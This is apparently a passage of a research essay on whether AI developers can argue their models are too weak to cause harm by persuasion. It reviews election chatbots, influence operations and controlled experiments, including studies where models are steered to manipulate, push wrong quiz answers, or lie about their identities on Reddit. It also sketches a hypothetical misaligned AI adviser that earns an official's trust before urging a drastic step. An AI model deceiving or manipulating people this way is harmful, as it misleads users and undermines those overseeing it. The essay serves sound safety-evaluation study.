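3. the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation;
4. genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

Linch's best guess is that current systems fall between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. The experiments alone would put them at the professional level or above, and he thinks the newest models may be capable of more than either experiments or everyday use have shown. But he sees much less AI persuasion in the world than he would expect from systems that good, and he trusts this overall impression more than the experiments, "with moderate uncertainty". A single tier also can't show how ability varies between kinds of persuasion.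 A model might argue better than any professional but be very bad at founding a movement, and some routes to serious harm require only the ability to argue well.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Getting someone's attention is harder, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving would help a campaign but would probably not transform campaigning. Simon is discussing persuasion by reasons that people can inspect and reject, so his argument doesn't directly cover a model that lies or threatens.

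*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raised similar doubts. It suggested that models might add little, either because they would not improve on the most persuasive messages humans can write or because messages for opposite sides would cancel out. The first reason looks weaker since Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that models beat professional persuaders in conversation. The second still makes sense for elections, but it applies less well to a biologist talking alone with a chatbot, because no rival campaign is arguing the other side.

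### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI. That is more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 elections (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers undercount these ads, which they find through news stories, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). More than 90% of the estimated spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

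This is a lot of money, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can persuade anyone. One ad showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in Greek costume inside a Trojan horse. AI produced the pictures, but the campaign presumably chose the message, and viewers couldn't argue with the video as they could with a chatbot. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that such ads may have failed partly because they were often absurd. The judgement that the ads failed also comes from strategists and analysts, not from a comparison between voters who saw them and similar voters who didn't. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports that a New York University centre thinks the ads are more likely to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change votes.

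Chatbots that text voters are a better test, because the model holds the conversation itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of one campaign's targeted voters replied.

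Other campaigns also had trouble getting voters to reply. A group supporting Chris Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that, before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, it sent chatbot texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, gives a higher reply rate of 5–10% in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But he also says that the firm's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

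Tadepalli says 10–20% of the people who answered the first campaign kept talking for an hour or more. Santalucia gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which can take much less than an hour, so the claim of an hour or more deserves some caution. All of these numbers measure willingness to talk rather than persuasion. A campaign could have a very low reply rate even if its chatbot convinced everyone who replied.

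Tadepalli offers his last piece of election evidence to address this. If AI messages had changed many minds, he argues, the side that used them most should have outperformed its polls. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, a figure he takes from the Washington Post.

That is decent evidence that AI ads did not win the election for Republicans, but it is not much evidence about chatbots. If one in ten of the people who replied to the first campaign changed their vote, that would be 0.17% of the people it texted, far too few to detect given a polling error of four points. The parties may also have used chatbots differently from ads. The candidate CBS News describes is a Democrat, and the group behind the Wisconsin texts had earlier supported Democratic-aligned judges in Pennsylvania.

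Campaigns are also still learning to use AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI ads to be as good as any others by 2028. A developer who relied on the 2026 results in a safety case would have to argue that those results will still hold once people have had more practice.

### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than election campaigns, but Tadepalli thinks their record of influencing people is even worse. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT. The first covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

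Ben Nimmo, who researches influence operations, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020 to grade an operation by how far its material travels. In category 1 the material stays in one community on one platform. In category 2 it reaches either several platforms or several communities, and in category 3 it reaches several of both. In category 4 mainstream media pick it up, and in category 5 celebrities repeat it. An operation reaches category 6 if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

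A score of 2 therefore means that few people outside the operation's own circle noticed it. Like the reply rates, the score measures reach, not how the posts affected the people who read them. The scores also date from 2024, well before the models that beat professional persuaders in experiments.

The evidence is also subject to selection bias, because OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and clumsy operations are presumably easier to find than skilful ones. Private conversations may leave outsiders nothing to find. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that watchdogs can't track what a chatbot tells one person, whereas journalists and the public can see a false advertisement and complain about it.

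Sceptics reply that an operation can hide its accounts, but if it changed enough minds to matter, the change should show up in election results or public opinion. This is why Tadepalli finds the absence of such a swing so compelling. The argument works for influence that has to reach millions of people before it does any harm. But if a model persuaded one engineer to copy some files, the effect would not appear in any poll, and the company might not find out either.

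### Why success in studies may not carry over

Tadepalli explains the gap by comparing a typical study with ordinary life. People in a study have signed up for it, so the model already has their attention. He thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. They read long, coherent paragraphs and trust the source by default. A political canvasser, by contrast, has to start talking before the voter closes the door. Campaigners anticipated this problem, and according to a report in The Spokesman-Review, the challenge would be to get sceptical voters to talk to a chatbot at all.

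A little arithmetic shows how much attention can matter. David Rand, a Cornell professor who helped run an election experiment, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that a conversation of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. Suppose a campaign could either show everyone on a list an ad or send everyone a chatbot text. If the ad has an average effect of *e*, a conversation has an effect of 4*e*, and only 1.7% of people reply, then the average effect of the texts is

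$$0.017 \times 4e = 0.068e$$

or about a fifteenth of the effect of the ad. This assumes that everyone watches the ad and that a text without a reply does nothing, which is unfair to the chatbot, but the gap is large. A chatbot can be much more persuasive than an ad and still be nearly useless to a campaign.

The rest of the explanation has more mixed support. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people they were talking to a human expert, others to a layperson, and others to ChatGPT. The conversations reduced confidence in false political beliefs, and the effect did not seem to depend on who people thought they were talking to. So the model did not need people to have any special trust in AI. But none of the three was an obvious partisan, and people might react very differently to a chatbot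 from a rival party.

Goel's results also give some support to the idea that firmly held views are harder to change. The conversations had no clear effect on Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. But 29% of participants switched from a less accurate belief to a more accurate one.

### People who start the conversation themselves

The attention argument is convincing about campaigns, but it offers little reassurance about a public chatbot like Parley, which doesn't have to win people's attention because its users start the conversation. The 1.7% in the formula above is a limit on campaigns. An inability argument about Parley depends on the other number, how much the model can influence someone who is already listening.

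People already give chatbots this kind of attention on political questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised a Los Angeles voter to choose the incumbent mayor over another candidate. Neither story shows that a chatbot changed anyone's mind, but both voters had asked for help.

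Simon's point about existing views still applies, since a user who seeks out a chatbot may be just as stubborn as one who ignores it. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that pushes people further in the direction they already lean. That would change little for most voters, but it could push someone who already leans towards violence closer to it.

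A sceptic could also argue that if chatbots were powerful persuaders, their very large number of users would have produced some visible effect by now. This is a fair point, but these systems mostly aren't trying to persuade people. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views, and OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. The lack of a visible effect may therefore reflect how little the systems try to persuade, which wouldn't show that they are unable to.

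The campaign evidence has the same problem. The chatbots that CBS News describes work from approved material, and a campaign that lied to voters would risk a scandal. Linch expects AI persuasion aimed at serious harm to be dishonest, and he cites a covert Zurich experiment as an example of what dishonesty can achieve. In that experiment, AI accounts with invented identities seem to have been very persuasive on Reddit.

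### One person whose decision matters

An election result combines millions of choices, so it can't show how well a model could persuade one official who already relies on it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical official who ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the official's approval rating collapses. The AI helps repair the damage, and the official learns to listen when it objects. When the AI later presents evidence for a drastic step, the official hesitates but by then considers it the smartest adviser available.

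The adviser in this story already has the official's attention and trust, but Linch's tiers suggest a sceptical reply. Powerful people deal with professional persuaders all the time, including lobbyists, rivals and foreign diplomats, and they rarely do anything catastrophic as a result. A model somewhere below the median professional would be competing with many people who are more persuasive. The imagined adviser overcomes this because it has given excellent advice for a long time, which takes much more than persuasive skill. Parley would probably give bad advice about the infrastructure bill, and the official would then have good reason to stop listening.

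## How persuasive language models are in controlled experiments

Researchers can pay people to listen to a model, so they can measure how much it influences someone who is already listening, as Parley's users are. In the best recent experiments, models changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did, and got them to give away more money. But the sums were tiny, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could get someone to do anything costly, illegal or dangerous.

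### How such an experiment works

Researchers usually start by asking each participant how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns the participant at random either to a persuader or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect of the persuader is

$$\text{effect} = \text{average final rating of the persuaded group} - \text{average final rating of the control group}$$

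Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group ends at 46. The effect is the persuaded group's 13-point rise minus the control group's 1-point rise, or 12 percentage points. The control group's rise is subtracted because people often answer slightly differently the second time even if nobody has tried to change their minds. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because people who chose to argue about immigration might differ in other ways from those who chose not to.

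Published effects usually come from a statistical model that adjusts for things like each person's first rating. Each effect is reported with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

An average effect of 12 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that 12 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move. The difference might not matter much for an election, but it matters a great deal for an inability argument, because one person who moves a long way may be enough to cause serious harm.

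### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their four experiments, conducted from October 2025 to May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information, which had worked best in earlier research.

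The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 entrants, of whom the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters could also choose the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers, whose job is to win strangers over to a cause, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

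| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
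| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As before, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with the AI. Even so, every group of humans was less persuasive than the AI. No individual human seems to have matched it either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

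To help the debaters catch up, the coaching let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 points could easily have been chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). Compared only with the AI from the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after.

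The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI's speed and message length. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted version had to wait about 92 seconds and write about as little as the debaters. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt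 their partner had lied.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The restriction changed the AI's speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment may also have slightly overstated the AI's advantage, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. This matters if volume is the AI's main advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that a friend might be more persuasive than any stranger.

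A developer can make an inability argument even if its model persuades people at least as well as humans do. The comparison with humans is useful because there is a long record of what human persuaders have got people to do, and no record of similar length for models yet. If models are at least as persuasive as humans, the human record becomes relevant to them. But the experiments support the claim that they are at least as persuasive only for text exchanges of about a quarter of an hour on a policy proposal, conducted mostly by argument. Recruiting someone into a violent sect is a very different task.

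### Small gifts and real signatures

People can change their opinions easily because doing so doesn't commit them to anything, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in the fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant talked to a canvasser, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral chat, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

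Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from "nearly" three times in an earlier version. The exact multiple is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p.

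The experiment is more convincing evidence that there was an advantage than that it was threefold. It matters that real money changed hands, but the amounts were very small. Linch thinks the claim of a threefold advantage substantially overstates the result, since gifts of a fraction of a pound may be poor evidence about real donations. AppcoUK's canvassers had previously raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor, which is more than 36 times the most that anyone could give in the experiment. In the experiment, the canvassers also had to work by text, and people who have spent years talking to strangers may lose much of their skill when they have to type.

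There is other evidence that models can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Giving people information drove the effects on attitudes, as in other work, but there was no evidence that it drove the effects on behaviour.

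Opinion shifts are therefore a risky rough measure of a model's ability to get people to do things. A model could be excellent at changing views on housing policy but poor at getting anyone to act, or the reverse. If opinion shifts are this weakly connected to whether people give a signature, developers probably can't rely on them to predict whether a model could persuade someone to commit a crime.

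### Telling a model to manipulate

In the experiments above, the models mostly tried to persuade by giving reasons and facts. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

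Each participant had one of three experiences:

- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards.** The participant read a set of cards and didn't talk to a model at all. The cards also favoured one side.

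The last group was the control, so these studies measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. That is probably a harder comparison than a neutral chat. Researchers recorded whether people became surer of a view they already leaned towards, whether they switched sides, and whether they then took up two offers, one of which cost them part of a small bonus. In the policy studies, the offers were to sign a petition and to donate; in the investment studies, to see a financial adviser and to stake money on the chosen plan; and in the health studies, to see a health adviser and to pay for a trial of a food supplement.

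| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surer of a view | Both versions of the model beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | The model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the other two |
| Petition or adviser | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
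| Gave up bonus money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The model therefore did best on investment and worst on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak health results. The health cards, which supposedly contained reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and its safety training may have made it duller. If safety training caused the weak results, they are due more to that training than to a lack of persuasive ability.

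Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. On health and policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to become surer of their views. These comparisons combine the different conditions, so the differences may partly reflect how people in each country reacted to the tasks rather than how well manipulation worked on them. Still, a developer with users in India couldn't safely rely on tests of Americans.

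Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether a model that uses manipulative tactics more often is more likely to change people's views and actions. They used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. With explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% without it. Yet people's views and actions on policy changed about as often in both cases.

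Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked some other group. These are exploratory correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

These results don't show that manipulation is ineffective. The researchers looked for fairly crude tactics in short conversations, and about 70% of responses contained none of them even when the model was instructed to use them. The model without those instructions was not free of manipulation either, since it was arguing one side for a hidden purpose. The safer conclusion is that a developer can learn little about how far a model can influence people from counting its manipulative messages, because a model that rarely uses guilt or fear might be just as effective without them.

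### Voters, quiz players and earlier models

The effects are usually smaller in elections, where most people already have a side. Lin, Rand and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points. On a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points.

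The models influenced the candidate's opponents more than supporters, and they were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidate's character. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That might have made them more careful.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception with a quiz. Players earned money for correct answers to ten questions, while a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned more when players followed their advice, and the players knew the advice might not be helpful.

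| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Playing alone | 70.2% |
| Human pushing the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude pushing the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human pushing the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude pushing the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude raised players' accuracy more than human persuaders did when it told the truth, and lowered it more when it lied. When Claude recommended a wrong answer, players chose it 45.7% of the time. People playing alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude's lies lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

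Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Players at first followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each question. The decline was mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Players who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice much less afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did no better than humans overall but was better at misleading people. These results are somewhat reassuring about models whose lies people can quickly catch, but less so about a model that is usually right and lies once.

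*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no real difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This does not really conflict with the later finding that newer models beat experts in conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, which gives a model little chance to add facts in reply to what someone says. The results also varied a lot between studies, so the near-zero average may not describe any particular situation well.

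Older results are now mostly of historical interest. An AI debating system from 2021 couldn't match professional debaters. By 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 was about as persuasive as human writers in the company's own test, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Technically weak models could therefore already change some people's minds, but they weren't more persuasive than experts.

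### The Zurich experiment and the limits of ethics

People had agreed to take part in all the experiments so far except the covert Zurich experiment. In that experiment, researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile of what human users wrote.

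The gap between those figures is hard to interpret, because judging an argument is different from being persuaded by it and because the forum attracts people who are willing to reconsider. Linch was more struck by how easily the accounts lied. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. He considers the study unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic.

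The study was clearly unethical, because the researchers experimented on people who had not consented, some of whom may have confided in a counsellor who didn't exist. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. A proper ethics committee would insist on consent, but that changes what researchers can learn. People who know they are in a study may be more trusting or more suspicious than usual, and they can be fairly sure that nothing terrible will happen to them.

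Even mild deception in an experiment requires care. In the Google DeepMind studies, the charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz at the end so that nobody left believing in them. A debriefing can't undo a crime the way it can correct a false belief about a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment with people would be indefensible, so they use small, apparent harms as a sign of possible larger ones.

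Researchers have measured opinions, quiz answers, signatures, hypothetical investments and gifts of up to a few dollars, but not whether a model can get an engineer to copy secret files, a biologist to misuse a pathogen or an officer to ignore orders. They also haven't let a model spend months gaining the trust of someone lonely or angry and then ask for something dangerous. Other researchers can't easily look for warning signs in the conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts from its studies. The transcripts often contain personal details, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

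These limits could make the experiments overstate or understate the risk. Giving 20p to a good cause is easy, and most people who would do it would never hurt anyone, however good the argument. But the models in most of these studies argued openly and briefly, without threats or false friendships. Linch reports that people who run such studies find it hard to bring out a model's full persuasive ability, for practical and ethical reasons.

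A very poor result would be more informative than a good one. If Parley couldn't persuade people to change an opinion or give up 20p, even after a serious effort to train it to do so, it would be hard to believe that it could persuade an ordinary person to carry out a massacre. Leading models have already passed these easy tests, so the tests no longer provide that reassurance about them. Even for Parley, the reassurance would be incomplete, because a model that fails to persuade the average participant might still persuade one resentful biologist.

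## Whether social skill depends on technical skill

Nobody can ethically test whether a model could talk a biologist into an attack, so a developer might try to infer the answer from tests that are easier to run. If models that are bad at hacking, biology and AI research are reliably bad at influencing people too, then Parley's poor technical results are also evidence that it is bad at influencing people. Balesni and colleagues allow this kind of inference if the developer can justify it.

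Whether weak technical ability is good evidence of weak persuasive ability depends on how well one predicts the other across existing models. It also depends on whether someone could make a model more persuasive without making it technically stronger, because an argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm has to cover what the model could do after determined efforts to bring out its abilities, including further training.

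Even a fairly strong correlation leaves room for exceptions. Suppose both abilities follow bell curves across models, with correlation *r*. If a model is two standard deviations below average in technical ability, the probability that it is better than average at persuasion is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. With a correlation of 0.9, the probability is about 0.002%. With 0.6 it is about 7%, and with 0.3 about 26%. A better-than-average persuader isn't necessarily dangerous, but a developer who wants to skip persuasion tests needs a correlation near the top of that range.

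### Size matters less than training

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 19 models tried to shift the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

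Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added about 1.59 percentage points to their persuasive effect (1.07 to 2.13). The gain was a similar 1.83 points among open models given identical chat training. But among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.32 points, which was not clearly different from zero (−1.18 to 1.85). A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

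The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. What worked was a reward model, a second model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the most promising one. This added 2.32 points for the open models. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that is worth about as much as

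$$10^{2.32/1.59} \approx 29$$

times the training compute. Prompts mattered as well. Models that the researchers told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models that they simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

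This result is slightly less striking than it sounds, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote the replies and a much larger one chose among them, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could reach 9 points alone. Someone with access to GPT-4o could also have used it directly.

Even 6 points is more than the 4.7 points that ordinary online workers achieved in the later comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues. The two studies used different issues and instructions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a technically weak model can already argue about as well as an ordinary person.

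The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive, which means they got worse at a technical skill if getting facts right counts as one. About 81% of their claims were accurate overall, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The errors may not be what made the models more persuasive, though, because telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

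### Where larger models get their advantage

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 24 models wrote 720 short messages on ten American political issues, and 25,982 people took part (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*). Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters helped about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not reliably more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

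The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, on topic and in favour of the assigned position. Once they adjusted for these scores, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero. The smallest models were bad persuaders mostly because they wrote incoherently or went off topic. Once models could avoid these faults, extra size made them little more persuasive. Parley holds conversations that millions of people enjoy, so it would presumably meet this standard easily.

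Model size may matter more in conversation than in single messages, because the model has to respond to what people say. In the later experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The first study therefore probably understates how much more persuasive larger models are.

### One persuasion skill or several

Model size is only a rough measure of technical ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) measured ability more directly in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by giving 15 models a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions. They then ran the models through nine published persuasion tests, but left one out of most of the analysis because it was too unreliable. The table shows how closely the model rankings from the other eight tests matched the ranking by general ability, where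 1 means an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| What the model had to do | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Win another model over to a subjective claim | 0.90 |
| Write a rationale for one of two debate arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get another model to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
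| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Play a con artist asking for donations | −0.04 |
| Convince another model of a false claim | −0.57 |

A developer might still be able to infer weak manipulation from weak technical skill, even though scores on the two tasks that most resemble fraud and lying don't track general ability at all. The more capable models often refused those tasks, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. In the lying task, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of the paragraphs that should have defended it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only paragraphs that argued as instructed, the more capable models were also better at lying.

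An inability argument concerns efficacy, so the second way of counting applies, and its results support the developer's argument. The smallest models also came near the bottom of most rankings. But a low rank doesn't mean that a model is harmless, and the correlations for honest persuasion mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.7, which by the formula above allows for many exceptions. The listeners were also other AI systems, and neither ability test measured hacking or laboratory skill.

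The persuasion tests also ranked the models differently. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25. Leaving out direct refusals raised it to 0.34. Among the five strongest models, the average correlation was zero.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement between tasks on which models manipulate most. They ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios, in which a model might bargain over tokens, sell a defective product or secretly favour one candidate while serving on a committee. For each task, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when its instructions allowed it. The model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales, and the average correlation between the rankings for the first five tasks was 0.055.

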